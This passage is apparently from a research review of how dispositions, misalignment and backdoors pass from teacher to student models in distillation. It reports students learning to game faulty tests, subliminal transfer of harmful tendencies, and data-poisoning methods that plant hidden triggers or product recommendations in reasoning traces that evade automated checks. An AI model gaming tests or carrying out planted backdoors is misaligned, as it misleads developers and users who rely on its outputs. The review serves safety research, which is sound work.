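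EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has trained a model on coding questions followed directly by solutions, with no reasoning in between. The group wanted the model's own reasoning to lean toward exploits afterward, so it used solutions that exploited the tests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what honest code can pass on.

Even results from the student trained on code alone might be hard to interpret, since it could game the tests less just because it had stopped reasoning first. Azarbal suggests having another model write a new trace for each problem and program instead. The student would still learn to reason first, but without the teacher's own reasoning. If gaming still increased, the code would be the likely cause, unless the new traces also discussed the faulty tests.

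A simpler experiment would keep the teacher's traces but choose the ones that don't mention the tests. Azarbal predicted that halving the mentions this way would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. She evidently expected more of the effect to be subliminal when the student and the teacher were the same model.

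## Safety dispositions passed on through unrelated questions

In the test-gaming experiment, many traces discussed the faulty tests, so a careful reader could have guessed where the student's habit came from. A trait can also pass through text in which readers find no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le, et al., 2025) first showed this with lists of numbers, which contain no reasoning.

### Owls in number lists, misalignment in mathematics

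In the main experiment, a teacher model told to love owls continued lists of numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything but numbers in a strict format, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the rest. With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favorite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time. Number lists also passed on misalignment, a broad tendency to give harmful replies, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

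The experiment on reasoning traces used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The teacher solved mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only responses with a correct answer and a trace that showed no misalignment. The student trained on these responses gave misaligned replies to open-ended questions unrelated to mathematics. Control students trained on traces from aligned teachers did not, so the misalignment came from the teacher. Language-model classifiers could not reliably detect the teachers' traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read many examples.

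The mathematics comparison doesn't show how much the traces added, because every student in it trained on traces. A trace is not required, since students also acquired the trait from number lists, which are final answers with no reasoning before them. But the teacher could choose almost any numbers for a list, so it had far more freedom than it would have with a question that has one correct answer.

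A Qwen2.5 student trained on number lists written by GPT-4.1 nano picked up none of the teacher's traits. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model. The version published in Nature in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that traits pass only when the teacher and student have base models that are the same or matched in behavior.

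Cloud and colleagues also prove that one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output moves the student toward the teacher, as long as both began as the same model. A rough version of the argument, for the −log p loss, shows why the topic doesn't matter. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives to a response y, and let d be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher. Let g(y) be the gradient of log p(y), the direction in which the parameters should move to make y more likely. The teacher's probability for y then differs from the original's by about p(y) · (g(y)·d). Because g(y) averages to zero over the original model's own responses, the student's average step u on the teacher's responses is proportional to

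Σ p(y) · (g(y)·d) · g(y)

and therefore

u·d ∝ Σ p(y) · (g(y)·d)² ≥ 0

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the average step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The sum can be close to zero, however, and a small step toward the teacher may not produce any visible trait. The argument also requires a change in the teacher's parameters, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher whose preference for owls comes only from a system prompt.

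### The dispute over the mechanism

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a teacher's prompt, such as "You love cats", acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of the trait. Other models represent cats with a different direction, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) partly disagree in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. In their tests, students imitated a steering vector when the researchers had added one to the teacher, but not when the teacher had only a prompt.

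Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters. In one series, a Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized set of added parameters and fell back to 10.3% with the largest. Subliminal learning disappeared with full fine-tuning, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three open models, so the two accounts partly agree. Both groups relied mainly on preferences passed through number lists, and neither tested misalignment passed through mathematics traces. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the results with GPT models also depend on LoRA.

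### A teacher trained to accept harm

Developers seldom train student models on number lists, and the student is usually a different model from the teacher. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested this more typical case with useful questions, correct solutions and students built on other base models.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to have opposite attitudes to risk, using the same 22 scenarios, each of which stops at a decision. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to go ahead because two percent was low enough. During training, the researchers also pushed each model's internal activations toward the opposite choice, so that it had to learn to resist.

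A third version was trained on neutral habits in the same format, such as giving distances in meters, to control for the effect of the format itself. In an earlier pilot, training a teacher on statements about undesirable personality traits raised the share of test scenarios in which it chose the harmful option from 47% to 74%. But a control trained on unrelated statements in the same format reached 65%, so the format alone produced about two-thirds of the increase.

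The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between pursuing its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. *Harm avoidance* is the share of these scenarios in which the model avoids the harm. In other scenarios, only property is at risk, and *control pragmatism* is the share of these in which the model pursues its goal. A model that avoids any risk of harm, even to property, will score high on harm avoidance and low on control pragmatism.

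Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios before training. The harm-accepting version did so in 24.9%, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the neutral control in 48.6%. Their scores on knowledge tests and how often they complied with harmful requests did not change significantly.

Tang and Yen then gave all of these models 16,364 questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. The models wrote step-by-step solutions that ended in a letter or a short final answer. The researchers kept only the 6,943 questions that the original model and all three trained versions had answered correctly at least once. The training text contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Solutions averaged about 550 tokens, much shorter than the traces that R1's students learned from.

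### Gaps between students of opposite teachers

Each student trained on correct solutions from one version of the teacher. The table gives harm avoidance in percent, and the gap is the harm-avoiding column minus the harm-accepting column. The last three rows show results from repeating the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher.

| Teacher | Student | Student before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
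|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.26 | 45.56 | 31.01 | 58.73 | 27.72 |
| Qwen | Ministral-8B | 13.98 | 25.05 | 18.94 | 34.16 | 15.22 |
| Qwen | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.09 | 44.66 | 28.05 | 51.53 | 23.48 |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.26 | 26.62 | 30.77 | 44.32 | 13.55 |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 13.98 | 11.31 | 10.40 | 16.36 | 5.96 |
| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.09 | 31.01 | 30.34 | 30.68 | 0.34 |

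The two Qwen teachers differed by 31 points, so a gap of 27.72 means that Qwen2.5-7B reproduced most of that difference. But 27.72 is the largest gap from three training runs. The other two were 18.7 and 23.2 points, and the average is about 23. Granite's gap of 23.48 is also the largest of three, which average just under 20. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher was clearly more harm-avoiding in every run, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

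Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same family as the Qwen teacher, but Granite is an IBM model, so its gap is better evidence that a disposition can cross between families. That result seems to contradict the finding that number lists pass on traits only between closely matched models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points to later work in which traits did cross between models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects, as Tang and Yen's did. A worked solution is also ordinary language, so it may reflect a teacher's caution in ways that another model can pick up, such as how often it qualifies a claim, whereas a list of numbers has little room for such signs.

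The Mistral teachers had weaker effects. Granite's results barely differed between the two, although the teachers themselves, at 21% and 48%, were almost as far apart as the Qwen teachers. Tang and Yen did not find out why.

The students of the original teachers are an essential control. Granite's harm-avoidance score rose from 24.09% to 44.66% after training on the original Qwen teacher's solutions, but only to 28.05% after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen teacher. The harm-accepting teacher therefore prevented most of the improvement Granite would otherwise have made. Without the control, a developer who saw the score rise slightly might conclude that this teacher had done no damage.

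### What the disposition covers

In one ManagerBench scenario, a delivery fleet can halve its delivery times at a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Granite's two students list the same benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher treats the risk as acceptable because other companies already take it, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher prioritizes the duty to protect people. When the prompt asked only for the choice, without reasoning first, the students of the harm-accepting teacher still chose harm more often.

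The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more cautious about property. Qwen2.5-7B's control pragmatism was 85.4% with that teacher and 95.3% with the harm-accepting one. So the teachers passed on different balances between goals and risks, not just different levels of concern for people. The effect did not extend to refusals, since the students' compliance with harmful requests on two other benchmarks did not vary consistently with the teacher.

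In PropensityBench, which tests agents, a legitimate tool keeps failing while a harmful, forbidden one remains available. Tang and Yen looked at the scenarios in which Granite used any tool. When the forbidden tool had an openly harmful name, Granite called it in 74.7% of these scenarios after training on the harm-accepting teacher and in 68.1% after training on the harm-avoiding one. This is weaker evidence than ManagerBench provides. PropensityBench counts unfinished scenarios as safe, and if it counted them as failures, the two Granite students would score about the same on five of the six kinds of pressure. Qwen2.5-7B showed a difference in the same direction, but it seldom used tools after distillation.

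### Two percent of the tokens

Tang and Yen investigated whether divergence tokens explained the gap. At each position in a solution, they gave both teachers the preceding text and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. They counted a token in the solution as a divergence token if it was the top prediction of the teacher that wrote the solution but not the other teacher's. In a made-up example, after "the load is", the harm-accepting teacher's top prediction might be "spread" and the harm-avoiding teacher's might be "distributed".

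Such tokens made up about 2% of positions, or roughly eleven per solution. The most frequent were articles, punctuation and formatting marks, and none of the forty most frequent for either teacher was related to safety. Whether a word was a divergence token depended more on its context than on the word itself. For example, "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's solutions and in none in the other teacher's.

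Some of the words that most separated the two teachers also occur in the teachers' training phrases. "Spread", "round" and "how" appear in the harm-accepting continuations, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" in the harm-avoiding ones. Training on 22 short scenarios may have made each teacher slightly more likely to use its own training phrases, even in answers about physics. These words are a small part of the divergence tokens, but they suggest that some of the differences in wording came from how the researchers built the teachers. Teachers that acquired the same attitudes from more varied text might differ on a different set of words.

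To test whether divergence tokens carry the disposition, the researchers left them out of the loss and trained the students again. As a control, they instead left out the same number of randomly chosen positions where the teachers agreed.

| Student | Positions left out of the loss | Harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Harm-accepting teacher (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.73 | 31.01 | 27.72 |
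| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.11 | 31.01 | 27.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.29 | 31.68 | 19.61 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.53 | 28.05 | 23.48 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.63 | 27.53 | 26.10 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.33 | 36.83 | 9.50 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens cut the gap by 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and by 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out tokens at random. Accuracy on science questions stayed about the same.

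Granite's result is more convincing than Qwen2.5-7B's. Granite's gap fell to 9.5 points, well below 16.7, the lowest gap in its three ordinary runs, where nothing was left out. Qwen2.5-7B's gap fell to 19.6 points, but one of its ordinary runs had a gap of only 18.7, so part of its reduction could be variation between runs.

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of random numbers that no teacher had written, and could change a model's stated favorite animal just by choosing which numbers to leave out of the loss. This is another reason for caution, because choosing which tokens to leave out can create a preference as well as remove one, and a control that leaves out random positions does not rule this out. In Tang and Yen's experiment, though, the two students moved closer together in both cases, as expected if leaving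 out tokens removed a signal.

Much of the gap remained even for Granite, whereas in an earlier test on number lists the same treatment largely suppressed the trait. One likely reason is that the definition of a divergence token depends only on each teacher's first choice. If one teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, it is the first choice of both and the position doesn't count, but a student could still learn the difference over thousands of solutions. The divergence tokens also stayed in the text, so the students still read them while learning to predict the words that followed.

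### Rewriting, preference training and scores without text

Tang and Yen tested whether the disposition depended on the exact wording of the solutions. They had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the Qwen teachers' solutions in its own words, then trained all three students on each rewritten set. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more harm-avoiding than the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

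The gap was about 4 points when Ministral both rewrote the solutions and learned from them, but about 27 when Granite rewrote them for Qwen2.5-7B. The rewriting model also influenced the student separately from the teacher. Ministral, the least harm-avoiding of the three models, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score so much that even the student of the harm-avoiding teacher scored 10 points lower than before training.

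These paraphrases stayed close to the originals. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote them, over 90% of the words that had been divergence tokens still appeared somewhere in the new text, and almost two-thirds of them were divergence tokens again. The experiment shows that light rewriting is not enough, but a summary or a solution that uses another method might remove more.

Further safety training on preference pairs reduced the problem without eliminating it. This method shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favor the better one, and here it used 5,000 pairs from a public safety dataset. For Granite, the difference in harm avoidance between the student of the harm-accepting teacher and the student of the original teacher fell from 16.6 points to 7.0, and both students became far more harm-avoiding. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference fell only from 14.6 points to 12.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on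 safety responses from the same dataset lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students.

Diluting the data worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. When half of its solutions came from the original teacher and half from the harm-accepting teacher, the Qwen student's harm avoidance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a student taught only by the original teacher. Granite needed three-quarters of its solutions from the original teacher.

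In a last experiment, the students never trained on a teacher's text. Each student wrote its own response y to a question q, and a Qwen teacher only scored it. Training reduced the average of

log S(y | q) − log T(y | q)

where S is the student's probability for the response and T is the teacher's. The student therefore became less likely to write what the teacher found improbable. The table gives harm avoidance in percent, averaged over three runs.

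| Student | Scored by harm-accepting teacher | Scored by original teacher | Scored by harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

The gaps were 7.4 and 9.1 points, smaller than those from training on text. But the scores-only students also trained at a tenth of the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that scores pass on less than text does. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, however, found that when students began as the same model as their misaligned teacher, misalignment passed more strongly through scores on the student's own writing than through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing. In either case, a developer can't make a teacher safe just by inspecting the text it writes, because the student may never see that text.

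### A comparison with answers alone

Tang and Yen trained no students on final answers alone. The loss covered the whole response, and "direct answering" in their paper refers to a prompt used in testing. Their gaps therefore measure the effect of changing the teacher while the questions stay the same and every answer is correct, not how much of the disposition would have passed without the traces. On multiple-choice questions, however, the final letter was the same whichever teacher wrote the solution, so the gap there must have come from the text before the letter.

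One study of misalignment, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), compares training on traces with training on answers. It examines inoculation prompting, the method Anthropic used against test gaming. Inoculation prompting can leave misalignment that returns when a later prompt repeats the training instruction, rather like a backdoor. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on responses that another model had written with its reasoning switched on. They used either the full responses or the responses with the reasoning removed, and then tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with the instruction from training.

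| Training text | Misaligned replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Responses written without reasoning | 18.4 |
| Responses written with reasoning, trace removed | 6.3 |
| Responses written with reasoning, trace kept | 3.1 |

The extra transfer from the traces was negative here, at about −3 points. Most of the improvement over the first row came without any traces in the training text, so the model probably wrote different answers when it reasoned first. The traces may have reduced misalignment further by linking the bad behavior to the instruction, which would make it easier for the student to treat that behavior as a special case. The student trained on traces may also have reasoned before replying and avoided some bad replies as a result.

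This result doesn't automatically apply to Tang and Yen's students. In their data, the disposition was hidden in correct answers to science questions, whereas inoculation prompting explicitly asks for the behavior in the training prompt. A trace can explain bad behavior that a student would otherwise copy without context, but it can hardly explain a disposition it never mentions.

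## Backdoors placed in the reasoning and backdoors placed in the answer

Tang and Yen could not control where in a solution their teachers' attitude to harm appeared, but researchers who study data poisoning can choose where to plant a behavior. Acting as the attacker, they alter either the reasoning traces or the answers, train a student on the altered data, and check where the planted behavior, usually a backdoor, appears.

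Two studies altered only the reasoning traces and kept the correct final answers, which makes these cases of clean-label poisoning. A developer who checks only the answers would find nothing to remove. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) made the reasoning drift to a different problem from the one asked. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) added an extra behavior to the reasoning, such as recommending a product.

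Three other studies used ordinary replies with no separate trace. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) put a trigger into some of the questions and a refusal into the matching answers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) and *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) planted the backdoor in the teacher, then trained students on the teacher's output for questions without the trigger.

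ShadowCoT, an earlier attack described by Foerster and colleagues, altered both the reasoning and the answer. Its examples contain a trigger, a corrupted trace and a wrong answer that follows from the trace. The table sorts the studies by what the student's training text contained.

| | Clean answers | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean traces | Ordinary distillation | None of these studies |
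| Altered traces | Foerster and colleagues; Chaudhari and colleagues | ShadowCoT |
| No traces | De Muri and colleagues; Mansurov and colleagues | Sumit and colleagues |

ShadowCoT can't show whether the trace or the answer caused the effect, because both push the student in the same direction. The untested counterpart to trace-only poisoning is training a student on sound reasoning followed by an altered answer. That experiment would show how much an answer can influence the student when the trace supports a different one.

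### Altered traces that seldom changed the answer

Foerster and colleagues started from s1K, a public set of 1,000 questions with long reasoning traces and answers. They added examples built on four similar arithmetic problems. The task in each is to find the last three digits of a factorial or of a product of Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. In the added examples, the reasoning begins with the given problem, switches to another of the four as if the two were equivalent, and solves that one. The final answer is still correct for the original problem. The problem itself triggers the switch, so there is no trigger phrase.

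The student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with LoRA. The researchers then asked it each of the four problems 100 times, with numbers that were not in its training data.

| Altered examples | Share of training set (%) | Traces ending on another problem (%) | Answers about another problem (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.0 |
| 60 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 67.0 |
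| 120 | 10.7 | 30.8 | 4.5 | 66.0 |
| 210 | 17.4 | 63.8 | 14.0 | 68.0 |

In training, the student had nothing to switch to on the fourth problem, so these totals understate how well it learned to switch. Excluding that problem raises the 63.8% to 85%.

With 210 altered examples, almost two-thirds of the traces ended on the wrong problem, but only one in seven answers did. The last two columns show that 63.8% of traces went wrong and 68% of answers were right, so nearly a third of the responses must have combined a trace about the wrong problem with a correct answer.

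Foerster and colleagues conclude that the trace and the answer are partly disconnected. They suspect that the student learned to associate the altered reasoning with the marker that opens the trace and normal reasoning with the marker that opens the answer. In responses that mistakenly contained extra markers, the reasoning tended to change direction at each one. If they are right, the poisoning changed what the student writes in a trace but not the reasoning that produces its answers. They call this an emergent form of robustness.

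The paper also says the student catches its own mistakes. In one trace, the student alternates between reading the question as about factorials and as about Fibonacci numbers. But only 17 such cases appeared in 680 responses, so self-correction explains little of the gap.

A simpler explanation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the student copied the pattern in its training data. Every altered example had a trace about the wrong problem followed by a correct answer, so a student that copied this text perfectly would also give correct answers that seem disconnected from their traces.

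In one variation, the researchers altered the answers as well as the traces for one of the three switches, and left the answers correct for the other two. The student's answers followed the wrong problem 84% of the time for the switch with altered answers, while the average for the other two stayed at 14%. The student could therefore apply a switch in its answers when the training answers also applied it, which looks more like faithful imitation than resistance to poisoning.

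The 14% figure is probably too low a measure of how much the traces influenced the answers. Large factorials and long products of Fibonacci numbers both end in 000, so a student that solves the wrong problem often gets the right number anyway. In a few responses, the answer went back to the original problem but kept the number from the wrong one. The researchers counted an answer as altered only if it was recognizably about a different problem, so they would have missed both cases. Still, coincidences with factorials can't explain the whole gap between traces and answers, because the ratio was about the same in two sets of coding problems, where 41% and 36% of the traces switched but only 9% and 8% of the answers did.

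### Altered traces that changed answers to other questions

Chaudhari and colleagues used the same public set and got a very different result from far fewer examples. They altered the traces of ten organic chemistry problems, 1% of the set, and left the questions and answers alone. The main student was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each behavior, they asked 100 test questions of a kind that did not appear among the training questions. A separate experiment altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, again 1%. (A VPN, which appears in two of the rows, is a service that encrypts a user's internet traffic.)

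| Planted behavior | Altered traces | Test questions | Answers showing the behavior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending an invented textbook | Chemistry | Chemistry study materials | 79 |
| Defining a chemistry concept too narrowly | Chemistry | The same concept | 43 |
| Recommending one company's VPN | Chemistry | Online privacy | 69 |
| Overstating the anonymity a VPN provides | Chemistry | Online privacy | 22 |
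| Using an unverified code library | Programming | Collecting data from websites | 98 |

The untrained model showed none of these behaviors. In the test that varied the number of altered traces, neither did a student trained on clean data. The students with the two planted chemistry behaviors did not show them on other subjects, such as physics, so the subject of the question worked as a trigger.

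A developer would have had little reason to suspect the student with the planted VPN recommendation. Its MATH-500 score rose from 78.0% to 88.2% with training, presumably because the other 990 traces taught it to reason at length. Further training on clean traces would not have removed the backdoor. In one test, this reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Preference training on mathematics reduced the rate from 60% to 51% in a student with 3 billion parameters, but also lowered its MATH-500 score by almost 13 points.

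Larger students learned the behavior more readily than smaller ones. Changing how long the main student could think before answering barely affected how often it recommended a product, so it did not need a long trace to do so. It seems to have learned a direct link between a subject and a product.

The experiment shows that a behavior can move from traces in the training text to answers at test time. It is weaker evidence that reasoning patterns carry over from one task to an unrelated one, which is how Chaudhari and colleagues describe the result. Although the privacy questions were new to the student, the altered chemistry traces it trained on already contained reasoning about privacy linked to the product.

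The study included no student trained on altered answers and none trained on the same questions without traces. A student trained without traces would almost certainly have made none of the recommendations, because they appeared only in the traces. If so, the traces added close to the full 79 points of transfer for the textbook. But this is because the researchers put the behavior only in the traces. Putting ten recommendations in the answers might have worked equally well.

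Traces do give an attacker one practical advantage, because they are hard to check. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to flag examples with inconsistent reasoning. In one coding set, it flagged 64% of the altered examples but also 44% of the clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the consistency of each trace. When another model had blended in the extra content smoothly, a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean traces caught only 18% of the altered ones.

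### Why one attack reached the answers and the other mostly didn't

The two papers, which share several authors, both kept the training answers correct, so correct answers alone don't protect a student model. The weaker attack used up to 21 times as many altered examples, so the amount of poisoned data doesn't explain why it was weaker.

A more likely cause is that the studies differed in whether the altered examples included answers to the kinds of question used in the test. Foerster and colleagues tested the same four problems that they had altered. For each switch, the student had seen up to 70 examples in which the reasoning strayed from the right problem and the answer returned to it, so it learned to do both. Chaudhari and colleagues tested kinds of question that the altered examples didn't answer, so nothing in those examples taught the student to drop a VPN recommendation when someone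 asks about privacy.

This can't be a strict rule, because the students in the test-gaming experiment cheated more on the kind of problem for which their training answers were honest. Whether the trace conflicts with the answer may also matter. Someone can think about a VPN in the middle of a chemistry problem and still name the right chemical, but a calculation with Fibonacci numbers doesn't lead to a factorial. Foerster and colleagues' student had to learn to disregard much of the trace when it answered to fit its training data, but Chaudhari and colleagues' student didn't.

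The planted behaviors also differed in how much they changed the student's answer. Recommending a textbook adds a sentence to an answer that may otherwise be fine, whereas solving the wrong problem replaces the answer. Results within *Thought-Transfer* also suggest that the type of behavior matters. Planted falsehoods, which conflict with what the model has already learned, appeared much less often than planted recommendations, at 43% against 79% in chemistry and 22% against 69% in privacy. But even 22% from ten examples is more than 14% from 210, so the type of behavior is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

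Adding some privacy questions with ordinary answers to Chaudhari and colleagues' training set would help separate these causes. If the recommendations then became rare but the product still appeared in the student's traces, the training answers would be the main cause.

### Refusals planted in the answers

Sumit and colleagues planted a very simple backdoor in teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When a request contains a meaningless two-letter string, the model refuses with a fixed sentence of 12 to 14 tokens. Each teacher then answered 3,000 everyday requests, 150 of which contained the string. A smaller model from the same family trained on the teacher's replies and on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token.

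A student might learn such a backdoor from the 150 refusals in its training data alone, without copying the teacher's. To test this, the researchers trained other students without a teacher, using human-written replies to the same requests and the same 150 refusals.

They also checked whether the students responded to the exact string or to any odd string of letters. They measured

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with six similar strings

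The control is needed because a high refusal rate with the string doesn't show that the teacher is responding to that particular string. Qwen teachers trained with the string at the end of the request refused 99.5% of the time when it was there, but they also refused 99% of the time with the other strings, so their selectivity was 0.5 points. The table gives the students' selectivity in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

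| Student | Position of the string | Trained with a teacher | Trained without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | End of request | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, 1 billion | End of request | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | End of request | 80.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Random | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama, 1 billion | Random | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | Random | 53.7 | 9.8 |

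When the string was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students hardly needed a teacher to learn the backdoor. After training on 150 short refusals, they refused on the exact string 87% to 93% of the time. For these two families, an auditor would therefore be mostly wrong to assume that a student had inherited a backdoor it shared with its teacher.

The training data also affected where in a request the string could trigger the backdoor. Gemma teachers trained with the string at the end still refused 44% to 89% of requests when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those requests, because the string had always come at the end in the students' training text.

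For Qwen, the teacher did matter, mainly through the text it wrote. A student trained on the teacher's replies without its scores reached a selectivity of 39.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the student without a teacher. Both were trained on the same 150 refusals, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 replies, none of which involved the trigger. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small model learns replies from its own family more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few refusals. If so, the replies without the trigger helped the student learn the backdoor.

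### When the trigger never appears in the data

When the transfer data contained no triggered requests, selectivity stayed within 0.4 points of zero for all three families, however thoroughly the researchers had planted the backdoor in the teacher. With the string at the end, Qwen's student learned the backdoor from 150 triggered requests but not from 60.

De Muri and colleagues had found much the same with six existing backdoors, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was present, the six teachers complied between 10% and 93% of the time, while students trained on the teachers' scores for clean requests complied less than 6% of the time. Most of these triggers were odd strings or unusual phrases that hardly ever occurred in the students' training data.

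The researchers then built backdoors whose triggers combine several common words. The full combination is rare, so the teacher almost always gives normal replies to clean requests, but single words from it appear often. One student answered harmful requests 24% of the time with the trigger and 2% without it. In the strongest case, the rate with the trigger was about 60%. The backdoors transferred more strongly when more training examples contained at least one of the words, and single-word triggers transferred poorly.

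Some of the high rates have little to do with the trigger. A Qwen student complied with 63% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45% when it wasn't, so distillation had mostly weakened its safety training in general. A harmless backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model reply in French, avoids this ambiguity. A Llama student with this backdoor replied in French 63% of the time with the trigger and 2% without it.

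De Muri and colleagues trained every student on scores, so their results don't show whether text alone would have been enough. Mansurov and colleagues compared text and scores directly. They gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a refusal backdoor, using four triggers, one of them made of common words. They then trained students of two sizes on the teachers' text or scores, with no triggered examples. The table gives the average refusal rate for the common-word trigger when the training requests were everyday questions.

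| Training | Refusals with the trigger (%) |
|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 0.8 |
| Teacher's replies | 1.1 |
| Teacher's scores for the same requests | 57.5 |

Students trained on text inherited essentially none of the backdoor behavior. Across all four triggers, they refused 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.2% before distillation. These figures include students trained on lists of numbers. One Gemma student trained on scores refused 85.5% of the time. Most of these figures come from a single run, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

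The likely reason is that a written reply records only the tokens the teacher chose. If a clean question contains one of the trigger's words, the backdoored teacher still answers normally, but it may give the opening of a refusal a slightly higher probability. That increase recurs across thousands of examples, but a student can learn from it only by training on the teacher's scores instead of its text. On clean questions, the backdoored teacher and its original version would presumably choose different tokens only rarely, which would leave few divergence tokens for a student to learn from.

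The same text did pass on a broader trait. When Mansurov and colleagues trained the Qwen teacher on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, a small student trained on the teacher's everyday replies improved from 50.0% to 57.3% on the benchmark. A student trained on number lists reached 56.3%. When the teacher had not been trained on the benchmark, the students scored 49.2% and 47.4%, respectively. Training on a benchmark seems to change a model's writing on any subject, whereas a well-made backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. That could also help explain why DeepSeek's released students picked up almost none of R1's censorship, since their training data contained few questions that would trigger it.

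A teacher's text passes on a backdoor well when the trigger is in the training data, and the teacher's scores of the student's own writing can pass it on even more strongly. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the trigger in 2% of requests, the backdoor succeeded 57% of the time in a student trained on the teacher's replies and 89% of the time in one trained on the teacher's scores.

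These experiments on backdoored teachers used ordinary replies, so they don't show whether long traces would pass on more of the behavior. A trace covers more words and subjects than a short reply, which might give the teacher more chances to show the behavior even when the question is clean. Foerster and colleagues describe a related attack, DarkMind, in which instructions hidden in a model's system prompt are triggered by a phrase that comes up in the model's own reasoning. If a teacher had such a backdoor, checking the questions for triggers would not be enough to keep the behavior out of the student's training data.

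## The counting argument: how much a long trace can reveal about its teacher

A longer text can carry more information about how its teacher differs from other models. John Schulman quantifies a version of this idea in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He estimates that supervised learning provides bits in proportion to the number of tokens in each example, whereas reinforcement learning with a single reward provides about one bit per attempt. Kevin Lu applies the same estimate to distillation in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025).

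Both posts are about learning in general. Applied to dispositions, the argument is that a trace of thousands of tokens must pass on far more of a teacher's attitudes than a short answer does, because those attitudes can affect the wording in many more places. Part of this argument is a theorem, but the rest depends on how students learn, and token counts are a poor guide to that.

### The divergence between two teachers

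Suppose that either teacher A or teacher B wrote a response to a question x, and an examiner who knows both models exactly has to work out which. For each token, the examiner compares the probability that A would have written it with the probability that B would have. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence in favor of A when A is the real author:

D(A‖B) = E[ Σₜ ( log A(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) − log B(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ) ]

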